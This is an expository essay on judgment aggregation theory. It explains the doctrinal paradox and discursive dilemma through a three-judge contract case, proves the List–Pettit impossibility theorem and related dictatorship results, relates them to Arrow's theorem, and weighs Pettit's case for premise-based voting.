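# Voting on Reasons or on Verdicts: Premise-Based and Conclusion-Based Judgment Aggregation

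## How a vote on the reasons and a vote on the verdict can disagree

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments into one set when the questions depend on one another. Courts with several judges face this task, and so do hiring committees, city councils, expert panels and political parties. Much of the theory grew out of the fact that a group voting by majority can accept every reason for a decision and still reject the decision, even though none of its members has reasoned badly. Such a group has to settle whether its votes on the reasons or its votes on the verdict should count.

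### Three judges and a contract

The usual illustration is a lawsuit for breach of contract. In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2002), the political philosopher Christian List describes a court of three judges who must rule on two propositions to decide whether the defendant is liable. The first, P, is that the defendant did a certain act, which is a question of fact. The second, Q, is that the contract forbade that act, which is a normative question because it concerns what the defendant was obliged to do. The law makes the defendant liable (R) if and only if both P and Q hold.

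| | P: defendant did the act | Q: contract forbade it | R: defendant is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge applies the law correctly to what he or she believes. Judges 2 and 3 both clear the defendant, but for opposite reasons. Judge 2 thinks the defendant did the act but that the contract didn't prohibit it. Judge 3 thinks the contract prohibited the act but that the defendant never did it.

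Under the *premise-based procedure*, the court votes only on P and Q and works out R from the results. Judges 1 and 2 form a majority for P, and judges 1 and 3 form a majority for Q. Since P and Q together make the defendant liable, the court finds the defendant liable. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, each judge decides R individually and the court counts only those decisions. Judge 1 votes for liability and judges 2 and 3 vote against it, so the court finds the defendant not liable. The judges, their opinions and the majority rule are the same in both procedures, which differ only in the propositions put to a vote.

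P and Q are the *premises* and R is the *conclusion*. The *connection rule*, which every judge accepts, is that R holds if and only if P and Q both hold. The *agenda* is the set of propositions on which the court makes judgments, together with their negations. Here it consists of P, Q, R, the connection rule and their four negations. A *judgment set* contains everything on the agenda that one person (or the group) accepts, so judge 2's set consists of P, not-Q, not-R and the connection rule. The *profile* is the list of all the members' judgment sets, which is the table without its last row.

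List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, distinguish a judgment, which is all or nothing, from a credence, which is a degree of confidence. A judge who is 70 per cent sure that the defendant did the act still has to answer yes or no. List and Pettit also assume that every member's judgment set is complete (it settles each question on the agenda), consistent, and deductively closed (it includes every proposition on the agenda that follows from its contents).

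The last row of the table comes from *propositionwise majority voting*, which takes a separate majority vote on every proposition, including the conclusion. The court accepts P and Q, unanimously accepts the connection rule, and rejects R. These four judgments cannot all be correct, even though each of the three judges is consistent.

### Majorities with too few members in common

List and Pettit attribute the disagreement to the makeup of each majority. Judges 1 and 2 accept P, and judges 1 and 3 accept Q. A judge must accept both to accept R, and only judge 1 does. Even when each premise has majority support, the judges who accept both can be a minority, and the majority then rejects the conclusion.

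List turns this into an exact condition. Given the connection rule, a member can hold only four consistent judgment sets: one accepts both premises and therefore R, and the other three accept only P, only Q, or neither, and therefore reject R. In a group of n people, write a for the number who accept both premises, b for the number who accept only P, and c for the number who accept only Q. Propositionwise majority voting produces an inconsistency, and the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures give opposite verdicts, if and only if all three of these hold:

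- a + b > n/2 (more than half accept P)
- a + c > n/2 (more than half accept Q)
- a < n/2 (fewer than half accept both)

In the contract case, a, b and c are all 1, so the sums are 2, 2 and 1 against a threshold of 1.5. With three judges, no other mix of opinions meets the condition. Ties do not count as conflicts, because List lets the group break them in whatever way consistency requires.

The condition depends on a, which cannot be worked out from the separate tallies for P and Q. Suppose a court of nine accepts P by six to three and Q by six to three. If the same six judges accept both, R also passes by six to three and there is no conflict. If only four judges accept both, R fails by five to four, yet a premise-based court would still declare the defendant liable. The problem can go unnoticed partly because the tallies for P and Q are the same in both cases. As List remarks, a group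 that uses only one of the two procedures never reaches an inconsistent result, even when its members' opinions have the pattern that would generate one.

If x of the n members accept P and y accept Q, at least x + y − n accept both. In an assembly of 101 that passes each premise by 51 to 50, as few as one member may accept both, and the premise-based procedure then yields a conclusion that the other 100 reject. But if more than three quarters of the members accept P and more than three quarters accept Q, more than half must accept both, so the two procedures agree.

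With three premises, a majority can accept each premise even though no one accepts all of them. List and Pettit imagine an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They are to make the sacrifice if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. One employee doubts the danger, a second doubts the guard, and a third doubts that the loss is bearable. Each premise passes by two to one, so the premise-based procedure commits the group to a sacrifice that all three employees oppose.

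Under an "and" connection rule like this one, the two procedures can disagree in only one direction: a premise-based court may find a defendant liable whom a conclusion-based court would clear. The opposite can't happen, because a majority for R is a majority of people who accept both P and Q, so both premises must pass too. A defendant who knew the law but nothing about the judges would therefore have reason to prefer a vote on the verdict.

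### When either premise is enough

That advice fails when the law requires only one of the premises. In List's example, a court may hear a case (R) if and only if at least one of two possible grounds for jurisdiction, P and Q, holds.

| | P: first ground | Q: second ground | R: court may hear the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Judge 3 | no | no | no |
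| Majority | no | no | yes |

Two of the three judges think the court has jurisdiction, so a conclusion-based court takes the case. But two of the three judges reject each ground for jurisdiction, so a premise-based court turns the case away. It would be hard to write an opinion for the majority, because the two judges who find jurisdiction disagree about the ground for it.

This is logically the contract case with yes and no exchanged. "R if and only if P or Q" is equivalent to "not-R if and only if not-P and not-Q", so everything about the "and" rule still applies once each proposition is swapped with its negation. The two votes now conflict if and only if more than half reject P, more than half reject Q, and fewer than half reject both. The direction of the conflict also reverses, because a yes is now easier to get from the vote on the conclusion. Which procedure is stricter therefore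 depends on the connection rule.

### Where the problem came from

Several people found the problem before it had a name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* credits the French mathematician Poisson with a structurally similar observation in 1837, and the Italian legal theorist Roberto Vacca with another in 1921. Vacca's paper is available in English as *Individual opinions and collective deliberations* (Vacca 2013). Little is known about Vacca, a lawyer with philosophical interests who was born in Genoa in 1867 and died there in 1924. Spector (2013), in *The forgotten Roberto Vacca*, had to rely on a nephew for this outline of his life.

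Another forerunner was Guilbaud, a French scholar of social mathematics. The economist Kenneth Arrow had just published his theory of how individual preferences combine into a social preference, and in 1952 Guilbaud set out to extend it to "opinions" of every sort. Philippe Mongin (2012) writes in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory* that Guilbaud disliked the axiomatic method and avoided general proofs, which makes it hard to judge how far he got.

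The modern discussion starts with two American legal theorists, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who wrote in 1986 and 1993 about courts with several judges. They called the two methods "issue-by-issue" voting (premise-based) and "case-by-case" voting (conclusion-based). Sources disagree about when the contract example appeared. List's introductory web page *Paradoxes* places it in the 1986 article, but Mongin says the paradox is absent from that article. He says the name "doctrinal paradox" first occurs in a 1992 paper by Kornhauser alone, and the contract case followed in 1993. List and Pettit also cite a page of the 1993 article for the example, so the later date looks right. The original premises were that a valid contract existed and that the defendant's behaviour broke it. Mongin adds that Kornhauser and Sager made up the example because the real cases they had studied were too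 complicated for the paradox to be striking.

In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that the same trouble can arise outside courts, in any group that has to give reasons for its decisions, such as a promotions committee, a trust bound by a trustee's instructions, a party with a programme, or a church that explains itself in public. The questions can also come up at different times. List and Pettit describe a party that announces in January, after a majority vote, that it will cut taxes, and in June, after another vote, that it will raise defence spending. In September it must decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. The two earlier votes bear on the answer, and different majorities may have carried them. Pettit would extend the argument to political society as a whole, a step that Mongin regards as speculative.

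### Doctrinal paradox and discursive dilemma

Pettit called his generalised problem the "discursive dilemma", and many writers use that name and "doctrinal paradox" interchangeably. Mongin thinks this is a mistake. Kornhauser and Sager defined the *doctrinal paradox* as a clash between two procedures, where voting on the premises gives one verdict and voting on the conclusion gives the other. The *discursive dilemma* is a contradiction within a single set of majority judgments. In the contract case the two occur together, because the procedures disagree exactly when the majority judgments are inconsistent. But the definition of the doctrinal paradox, unlike that of the discursive dilemma, makes sense only if someone has already sorted the propositions into premises and a conclusion.

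An example from *Paradoxes* shows the difference. A panel of experts considers three propositions: that carbon dioxide emissions are above a certain threshold; that if they are above it, the world will warm by at least 2 degrees within two decades; and that the world will warm by that much. The entries in the contract table also fit this case if these propositions head the columns and each judge stands for a third of the panel. Every expert is consistent, but the panel as a whole accepts the emissions claim and the conditional and rejects the warming. Either the warming claim or the conditional could be treated as the conclusion, since one could derive the warming from the other two propositions, or reject the conditional because emissions are above the threshold and the warming will not occur. The panel's judgments are inconsistent whichever is chosen, even before anyone proposes a procedure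 for resolving the inconsistency.

The same pattern of votes appears in a puzzle from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though no single voter's ranking is circular. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, writes the puzzle as votes on "A over B", "B over C" and "A over C", and the yeses and noes match the contract table row for row.

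Grandi also shows that the constraints majority voting can never break when every member respects them are those that can be written as a list of conditions linking at most two propositions each, such as "if R, then P". Any two majorities share at least one member, so they cannot accept a pair of propositions that no consistent member could accept together. But three majorities may have no member in common. The contract rule contains the three-part condition "if P and Q, then R". Judges 1 and 2 accept P, judges 1 and 3 accept Q, and judges 2 and 3 accept not-R, so the majorities break this condition even though no judge belongs to all three.

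List and Pettit describe a group in this position as choosing between *individual responsiveness*, which means following the members' votes on every question, and *collective rationality*, which means holding judgments that are consistent with one another. The group can achieve collective rationality by deriving its conclusion from the premises the majority accepts. It can also keep its verdict and give up one of those premises, an option that is easy to overlook when the choice is described as one between premises and conclusion.

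Mongin objects that the move to the discursive dilemma discards the distinction between the issues in a case and the case itself, which matters to lawyers. The newer formulation also puts the legal doctrine on the agenda as one more proposition for the judges to vote on, when a judge may well regard it as a rule or a command to be applied. The objection is fair as a description of courts, but it doesn't affect the contract example, where all three judges accept the doctrine. The advantage of the newer formulation is its generality. As Mongin (2018) points out in *Judgment Aggregation*, it treats all propositions alike, so the theorist no longer has to classify them and can ask directly when consistent members produce an inconsistent group. That let List and Pettit look beyond majority voting and prove that no voting rule satisfying a few modest conditions always avoids the problem.

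## The List–Pettit theorem: why no even-handed rule avoids the problem

Majority voting is one of many ways to turn a profile into a group judgment set. A court could instead require two thirds of the votes to accept each proposition, or require unanimity, or even accept whatever a minority accepts. List and Pettit's 2002 theorem rules out all of these, along with every other rule that shares three features of majority voting.

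### The conditions

The theorem covers any group of two or more people whose agenda contains two atomic propositions, P and Q (ones without "and", "or" or "not"), along with the compound "P and Q" and its negation. In the contract case, "P and Q" can stand for the equivalent verdict R. The result also holds if the compound is "P or Q" or "if P then Q" (List 2009, *The theory of judgment aggregation*).

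The three conditions apply to the aggregation rule, which assigns a group judgment set to each profile.

*Universal domain* means the rule gives a result for every profile of complete, consistent and deductively closed judgment sets. Each of the three judges may hold any combination of opinions that logic allows, and the rule must still give the court an answer.

*Anonymity* means that the group's judgments don't depend on who holds which judgment set. If judges 1 and 3 swapped judgment sets, the court's judgments would stay the same.

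*Systematicity* has two parts. *Independence* means that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, so the court cannot use the votes on P and Q to decide R. *Neutrality* means that the group's judgment depends on the members' judgments in the same way for every proposition. If the votes of judges 1 and 2 are enough to establish that the defendant did the act, they are also enough to establish any other proposition on the agenda, including that the defendant is not liable.

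The theorem is that no rule satisfying universal domain, anonymity and systematicity yields a complete, consistent and deductively closed group judgment set for every profile.

"Consistent" here means only that the group never accepts both a proposition and its negation. A court could therefore accept P, Q and "not both P and Q" and still count as consistent. Deductive closure rules this out, because P and Q entail "P and Q", so the court would have to accept "P and Q" as well as its negation.

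### The proof

Systematicity makes the group's judgment on a proposition depend only on which members accept it, and anonymity narrows this to how many accept it. So if two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or reject both. The remaining step is to find a profile where this is impossible.

For a group with an odd number of members, List and Pettit start with the three judges of the contract case. They then have half of any remaining members accept both premises and the other half reject both.

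| | P | Q | P and Q | Not both P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Half of the others | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The other half | no | no | no | yes |
| Supporters in a court of five | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In a group of n members, P, Q and "not both" each have (n + 1)/2 supporters, so the group accepts all three or none.

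- If it accepts all three, deductive closure forces it to accept "P and Q" as well, and it has contradicted itself.
- If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "P and Q", since it has rejected the negation. "P and Q" entails P, so closure forces it to accept P, which it has rejected.

Majority voting fails in the first way. Minority voting fails in the second, because a court of five would accept "P and Q" on two votes while rejecting P and Q individually, which have three votes each. A court that required unanimity would accept none of the four propositions and so would reach no verdict.

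The proof is shorter when the group has an even number of members. Suppose half of them accept both premises and the other half reject both. "P and Q" and its negation then have n/2 supporters each, so the group must accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. (List and Pettit's profile is slightly different but produces the same tie.) This half of the theorem is unsurprising, since ties are a familiar problem. The odd case matters more because the problem arises there without any tied votes.

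### Six ways out

The conditions cannot all hold at once, so a group that wants a workable rule has to give one of them up. List and Pettit consider giving up each of the six conditions, both those on the rule and those on the group's judgments.

**Restricting the profiles.** Majority voting works well if the members' disagreements have a certain shape. A profile is *unidimensionally aligned* if the members can stand in a row so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. List and Pettit give this example:

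| | Person 3 | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 5 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Q | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| P and Q | no | no | no | no | no |
| Not both P and Q | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The majority accepts P, rejects Q and accepts "not both", which are exactly the opinions of person 2, who stands in the middle. A majority that fills one end of the row always includes the person in the middle, so the group's judgments match that person's on every proposition. The group's judgments are therefore consistent, because that person's judgments are consistent.

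The three judges in the contract case can't form such a row. Judge 1 is alone on R, judge 2 on Q and judge 3 on P. In a row of three, someone who is alone on a question must stand at an end, so all three would have to, but a row has only two ends.

In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) proves that on aligned profiles majority voting is the only rule that satisfies anonymity and systematicity and yields rational group judgments. With an even number of members, the group accepts whatever the middle two agree on and reaches no judgment only where the vote is tied. List suggests that alignment could arise when people disagree along a single dimension, such as liberal to conservative, and each proposition has a threshold on that dimension where acceptance turns into rejection.

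Alignment is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. Suppose that three judges out of five accept both premises, one accepts only P and one accepts only Q. The two dissenters have to stand at opposite ends, so the supporters of R have opponents on both sides and the profile isn't aligned. Yet P, Q and R all pass. The main problem with relying on alignment is that a group can't choose its profile. Some political theorists hope that discussion will align members' views, but List and Pettit cite Cass Sunstein's work on group polarization as a reason for doubt.

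A group that always adopts one member's judgments will be as consistent as that member, but this rule violates anonymity. In a milder version, which List and Pettit compare to the position of company directors, the person in charge steps in only when the votes conflict, and the members can appeal. This version also violates systematicity, because whether a majority's judgment on one proposition stands depends on the votes on others.

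A group can give some propositions priority by voting on them and deriving the rest. The premise-based procedure does this, but it violates systematicity because in the contract case P and "not liable" each get two votes and only P passes.

A group can avoid inconsistency by leaving some questions open. If it accepts only what all its members accept, its judgments will be consistent and deductively closed, but a single dissenter can leave a question undecided. A lower threshold also guarantees consistency if the group accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept, where k is the number of propositions on the agenda, counting each proposition and its negation as one.

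The contract agenda of P, Q and "P and Q" has k = 3, so on a court of nine a proposition needs more than six votes. Suppose P, Q and "not both" each got at least seven. Each would have at most two opponents, so at most six judges could reject one or more of them. At least three judges would therefore accept all three, which no consistent judge can do. A threshold of six doesn't guarantee consistency, because three copies of the original court give each of these propositions exactly six votes.

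Requiring seven votes ensures consistency but not closure. If seven judges accept P and seven accept Q, as few as five may accept both, and the court then accepts each premise but takes no position on liability. The court could also accept whatever its judgments entail, but then the verdict would pass with five votes while a premise needs seven, which would violate systematicity.

Later work showed that the threshold can be lower for large agendas. List explains that k need only be the size of the largest *minimally inconsistent* set on the agenda, a contradictory set that becomes consistent if any one member is removed. An agenda of ten propositions needs a threshold of nine tenths by the original formula, but two thirds is enough if no such set has more than three members. Even at two thirds, three judges out of nine could block any finding. List thinks the approach might suit bodies with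 a strong habit of consensus, such as the UN Security Council, but names stalemate as its drawback.

**Giving up consistency or closure.** The last two possibilities are to accept contradictions, or to accept P and Q without drawing the conclusion. List and Pettit reasonably dismiss both because such judgments cannot guide action.

### Is systematicity a fair demand?

List and Pettit describe their conditions as minimal, but they concede in a footnote that systematicity is demanding. Its neutrality part looks especially hard to defend. Anonymity already covers fairness to the members, and it is odd to think that a group owes fairness to propositions. A court may well want stronger support for the claim that the defendant did the act than for the claim that he didn't.

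On the contract agenda, the court can escape the problem by keeping independence and dropping neutrality. Suppose it accepts P, Q or R only if every judge accepts it, and otherwise accepts the negation. All the judges accept R exactly when they all accept both P and Q, so the court's judgments are always complete and consistent. The rule is anonymous, and it decides each proposition only by the votes on that proposition. In the original case, the court would reject P, Q and R.

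The trouble is the extreme tilt towards "no", since one judge can defeat a premise that the other two accept. Dietrich and List (2005), in *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*, prove that some tilt is unavoidable. They replace systematicity with *unbiasedness*, which requires only that the group treat each proposition and its negation alike. An unbiased group may settle P by majority and Q by a different method. But on the contract agenda, and on almost every other agenda discussed in the literature, no rule with universal domain and rational group judgments is both anonymous and unbiased.

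Dietrich and List prove that an unbiased rule of this kind must satisfy independence, so with anonymity only the number of votes for a proposition matters. In a court of three, unbiasedness then implies that exactly one of two totals, one vote or two, carries a proposition.

1. Suppose that all three judges accept P. Each then accepts R exactly when he or she accepts Q, so R and Q have the same number of votes.
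2. The court must accept P here. If it rejected P, it would have to reject R both when R had one vote and when R had two, and unbiasedness forbids that.
3. Having accepted P, the court must accept R exactly when it accepts Q. So whatever number of votes carries Q also carries R. By the same reasoning with P and Q exchanged, whatever number carries P also carries R.
4. The court therefore applies one standard to all three propositions. In the contract case P and Q have two votes each and R has one. If two votes carry a proposition, the court accepts both premises and rejects the verdict. If one vote does and two do not, it rejects both premises and accepts the verdict.

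So the logical connections between the propositions imply a uniform standard, which need not be assumed separately. This greatly weakens the complaint about neutrality. A group that treats its members equally and wants complete, rational judgments on every profile must either favour some propositions over their negations or let votes on one proposition affect another. Favouring a negation makes sense in a trial, where the claimant has to prove the case, but it is harder to justify when a panel of scientists is asked whether emissions exceed a threshold.

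The objection to the last condition, independence, is stronger. List and Pettit compare the contract case with a court of three irrational judges. Two of them accept both premises and the legal doctrine, yet reject liability. The third accepts the doctrine, rejects both premises and finds the defendant liable. Every proposition gets the same tally as in the contract case. A rule that satisfies anonymity and independence depends only on these tallies, so it has to give both courts the same judgments. The economist Donald Saari had made the same point about Arrow's conditions and concluded that a rule that ignores whether its inputs are rational cannot be expected to produce rational outputs. List and Pettit don't commit themselves to his conclusion, but independence does seem to exclude information a fair-minded group would want to use.

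The best defence of independence is practical, since groups that give it up expose themselves to strategic voting. List reports that a rule prevents members from getting a preferred judgment on any proposition by misreporting their opinions if and only if it satisfies both independence and *monotonicity*, which means that extra support never turns acceptance of a proposition into rejection. List still considers giving up independence the most promising way around the theorem. Doing so allows both the premise-based procedure and distance-based rules, which choose the consistent judgment set closest to the members' own.

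### Giving up equality among the members

Anonymity rules out more than dictatorship, since it also excludes rules that give a group's chair two votes without letting the chair decide everything. Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showed in 2006 that allowing such unequal votes doesn't avoid the impossibility. On the agenda of the 2002 theorem, any rule that satisfies universal domain and systematicity and yields complete, consistent judgments must be a dictatorship, meaning that the group always adopts the same member's judgments.

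List sets out the argument in a general form, but it is short in the contract case. A set of members is *winning* if the group accepts a proposition whenever exactly those members accept it. By systematicity, the same sets are winning for every proposition. Because the group must accept exactly one of P and not-P, a set is winning if and only if the set of all other members is not.

1. Adding members to a winning set leaves it winning. Let the winning set accept both premises, the added members accept only P, and everyone else accept neither. The group accepts "P and Q", so it must accept P, and the supporters of P are the enlarged set.
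2. The overlap of two winning sets, A and B, also wins. Let those in both sets accept both premises, those in A but not B accept only P, and everyone else accept only Q. The supporters of P are exactly A. The supporters of Q include all of B. The group therefore accepts P and Q, and must accept "P and Q", whose supporters are the overlap.
3. Repeating the second step shows that the members common to all winning sets form a winning set themselves. This core can't be empty, because if the empty set won, every set would win by the first step. Take anyone in the core. The set of everybody else lacks a core member, so it doesn't win, and therefore that person wins alone.

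The last step depends on completeness. If the group may leave questions open but must still accept everything that its judgments entail, the core can have several members, and the group accepts whatever all of them accept. Such a rule is called an *oligarchy*, and unanimity rule is the case in which the core includes everyone. Results by Peter Gärdenfors, by Dietrich and List, and by Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman show that on many agendas, allowing such gaps only replaces dictatorship with oligarchy.

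Other theorems also weaken systematicity to independence. Pauly and van Hees, and separately Franz Dietrich, found agendas on which independence leaves only dictatorships and constant rules, which give the same judgments whatever the members think. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, and later Dokow and Holzman, used three properties to determine exactly which agendas have this sort of problem.

- An agenda is *non-simple* if it has a minimally inconsistent set of at least three propositions. The contract agenda has one, consisting of P, Q and not-R.
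- It is *even-number-negatable* if some minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent when an even number of its members are replaced by their negations. Replacing P and Q in the same set gives not-P, not-Q and not-R, which is consistent.
- It is *totally blocked* if a chain of entailments leads from any proposition to any other, where each step may use further propositions on the agenda that are compatible with the starting point of the step and with the falsity of its result.

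The contract agenda is not totally blocked. From P, given not-R, one can infer not-Q, and from not-Q one can infer not-R. But no chain of inferences leads from a "no" to a "yes", because rejecting one premise is never a reason to accept the other. This is why the unanimity rule, which favours "no", works.

The table gives the agendas on which only dictatorships satisfy all the conditions in each set, for groups of three or more. All four results assume universal domain and complete, consistent group judgments. Unanimity preservation requires the group to accept whatever all its members accept.

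| Conditions on the rule | Agendas with only dictatorships | Contract agenda? | Ranking three options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | non-simple and even-number-negatable | yes | yes |
| Systematicity, monotonicity | non-simple | yes | yes |
| Independence, unanimity preservation | totally blocked and even-number-negatable | no | yes |
| Independence, unanimity preservation, monotonicity | totally blocked | no | yes |

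(In the first row, some agendas also allow an inverse dictatorship, where the group always accepts the opposite of what one member thinks.)

### The relation to Arrow's theorem

The last column concerns Arrow's 1951 theorem, which is about groups that must rank three or more options. Arrow required that the rule satisfy universal domain, that the group prefer x to y whenever every member does, and that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how the members rank those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*). He proved that only a dictatorship meets these requirements and always yields a coherent ranking.

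List and Pettit's theorem resembles Arrow's, but they show that neither follows directly from the other. Two of their conditions are stronger than Arrow's, since anonymity requires more than the absence of a dictator, and systematicity adds neutrality to Arrow's independence condition. But their theorem doesn't require the group to respect unanimous opinion. Their 2002 proof also concerns compounds such as "P and Q", whereas Arrow's rule that preferences must not be circular is a general statement about all options.

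The later theorems bring the two closer together. When rankings are written as judgments, as in Grandi's version of Condorcet's puzzle, the agenda of rankings over three options is totally blocked. Given "B over C", "A over B" implies "A over C". Given "B over A", "A over C" implies "B over C". Given "C over A", "B over C" implies "B over A", which reverses the initial "A over B". Dietrich and List (2013), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, therefore treat the result in the third row of the table, which generalises Arrow's theorem, as that theorem's counterpart.

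Rankings and judgments still differ in an important way. With rankings, majority voting can produce cycles once there are three options, which is also when Arrow's theorem begins to apply. With judgments, as Dietrich and List emphasise, majority voting can produce inconsistent results on an agenda that still allows a rule meeting the counterparts of Arrow's conditions. The contract agenda is one example. The contract case is therefore not a legal version of Arrow's theorem, because the court can meet those conditions by using a rule that favours one answer, while voters ranking three candidates have no rule that meets Arrow's.

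### Rules that are almost always consistent

Under all of these theorems, a rule fails if it goes wrong on a single profile, however rare. But a group might accept a rule that went wrong once in a million votes. Filmus, Lifshitz, Minzer and Mossel (2020), in *AND testing and robust judgement aggregation*, study such rules for P, Q and "P and Q". In their model, every member decides each premise by tossing a fair coin, and the group applies the same rule to the votes on each of the three propositions, rejecting any it doesn't accept.

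They prove that if the group's judgment on "P and Q" fits its judgments on P and Q in all but a small fraction of cases, then the rule must be close to an oligarchy or to a constant rule. "Close" means that the two rules give the same answer on all but a small fraction of possible vote patterns. That fraction shrinks towards zero as the inconsistencies become rarer, and the bound doesn't depend on the size of the group. An earlier result by Ilan Nehama had left open whether large groups could do better.

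Majority voting falls far short of this standard. If each member of a large group votes on the premises by coin toss, both premises pass about a quarter of the time. But only about a quarter of the members accept both, so a majority rejects their conjunction, and the group contradicts itself in about one case in four. This result depends heavily on the votes being random. Real judges hear the same evidence and tend to agree, so a rule that often fails on random votes might rarely fail on the profiles a court actually sees.

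## Voting on the premises

A group that votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them gives up systematicity, but its judgments are always consistent if it chooses the premises with some care.

### The procedure and its requirements

List and Pettit describe the procedure in general terms, and it comes down to four steps.

1. Choose premises that are logically independent, so that any combination of yes and no answers to them is consistent, and that together settle the conclusion.
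2. Take a majority vote on each premise.
3. If a vote is tied, break the tie by a rule fixed in advance.
4. Accept everything that follows from the results.

If the premises are not independent, the original problem can reappear among them. Suppose the contract court treats P, Q and R all as premises. If the connection rule is fixed, the court contradicts itself by accepting P and Q and rejecting R. The court could instead use the votes on P, Q and R to decide whether the rule is true. But Dietrich and Mongin (2010) point out in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* that the court would then have to reject a legal doctrine that all three judges accept.

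A group does not need full independence among its premises. When the group has an odd number of members, its majority judgments can be inconsistent only if some minimally inconsistent set contains three or more premises. A court can therefore safely vote on both "the parties signed a contract" and "the parties signed a contract before March", although the second implies the first.

If the premises don't settle the conclusion, the group may end up with no verdict. Suppose a committee should promote a candidate only if she is qualified, has enough experience and would work well with her colleagues. If it votes only on her qualifications and experience, it can turn her down when either vote fails, but it still doesn't know whether to promote her when both pass.

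If a court of four splits evenly on P, neither P nor its negation has a majority, so P is left undecided. The court could count ties against the claimant, or give the presiding judge a casting vote, though that would compromise anonymity. Either way, the court's judgments stay consistent, because every combination of answers to independent premises is consistent.

For the same reason, the group can replace the majority threshold with another quota, even a different one for each premise, as long as it accepts the negation of any premise that misses its quota. In the earlier court of nine, six judges accept each premise but only four accept both. With a quota of seven votes, both premises fail and the court clears the defendant, as five of its judges would. Two premises with seven votes each have at least five supporters in common, so this court never finds a defendant liable unless most of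 its judges do. But it can now clear a defendant whom most of its judges think liable, as happens when five judges accept both premises and four reject both.

When either premise is enough for the conclusion, a lower quota for accepting each premise can make sense. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit (2001) discusses an appellant who deserves a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three would grant a retrial, but each ground fails by two to one. Pettit suggests that if the worst mistake is to refuse a retrial to someone who deserves it, the court might dismiss a ground only when all the judges reject it, in which case the appellant gets the retrial.

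### Pettit's case for letting reasons bind the group

Pettit describes two ways for a group to respect reason. It can *individualise* reason, where each member thinks the matter through and the group counts the verdicts, or *collectivise* reason, where the group makes sure its own judgments fit together. He favours collectivising reason, and his main example is the premise-based procedure.

Pettit's argument begins with a republican theory of freedom, which holds that people are free to the extent that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives. A state has to tax and punish people, and this power is arbitrary unless they can ask for the reasons behind a decision, dispute those reasons and expect a fair hearing. Pettit applies the same standard to workplaces and community organisations.

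Suppose the contract court votes on the conclusion, and the losing claimant asks what he failed to prove. The court can't name anything, because most of the judges think the defendant did the act and most think the contract forbade it. If the court votes on the premises, the claimant wins, and the court can tell the defendant that she lost because it found that she did the act and that the contract forbade it. She can later overturn the verdict by discrediting either finding. Pettit calls a group *conversable* if outsiders can take its stated reasons at face value and hold it to them. He compares a group that isn't conversable to a person who says that he should get a car and that a Volvo is the best car for him, and then decides against a Volvo.

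Because judges often publish their individual opinions, the losing party could challenge each judge separately. Pettit argues that this isn't enough, for three reasons. First, a group outlasts its members. Second, many groups are too large for anyone to question each member. Third, a vote on the conclusion depends partly on how much the majorities for the premises overlap, and he argues that this overlap isn't a reason for or against anything. The third reason is less secure than the other two, because the overlap is the number of judges who think the defendant is liable, and defenders of the two procedures disagree about whether that number matters.

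Kornhauser and Sager (2004) object that Pettit personifies groups, and that he makes the group accountable for reasoned choice when the members should be. The objection applies more clearly to Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), where he claims that groups which collectivise reason are subjects in their own right, with beliefs and purposes that can differ sharply from their members'. The practical argument doesn't depend on this claim, because the losing party needs an answer whether or not the court has a mind.

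Pettit sees further benefits in voting on premises. Members who vote only on a conclusion can hide a prejudice more easily, and once they find one premise that fails, they needn't consider the others. He also thinks voting on premises is more likely to reach the truth if the group has to be right for the right reasons.

In many groups, members back a policy for different reasons, so there are no shared premises to vote on. Pettit argues that such groups still face the problem over time, because their past decisions constrain later ones. The political party that votes on tax in January, on defence in June and on other spending in September is an example. Suppose that it has ruled out borrowing and has three factions of equal size. The first wants lower taxes and more defence spending, and accepts that the party must then cut spending elsewhere. The second wants only the tax cut and the third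 only the extra defence spending, so neither sees any need for cuts elsewhere. By September the party has promised both the tax cut and the defence spending. If it votes afresh on other spending, it will reject cuts by two factions to one and have a programme it cannot carry out. If it is bound by its earlier decisions, it must make cuts that two factions oppose.

Pettit is right that the party can't put off this choice indefinitely, especially if its opponents are keeping track. But the party's premises are only the questions that happened to come up first. If it had started by voting to protect other spending and to raise defence spending, it would have had to refuse the tax cut in September, although two factions want it. Each order of voting overrides a different majority. Consistency alone is no reason to favour the older decisions, but the party may have other reasons, for example if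 voters have relied on what it announced in January.

### Revising a premise instead

Pettit accepts that the party could also go back on one of its earlier promises. A group collectivises reason whether it derives a conclusion from its premises (*modus ponens*) or keeps the conclusion and gives up a premise (*modus tollens*). His case for the premise-based procedure is therefore incomplete, because he has not yet given someone who wants the group to be consistent and answerable for its reasons any grounds for trusting the votes on the premises more than the vote on the conclusion.

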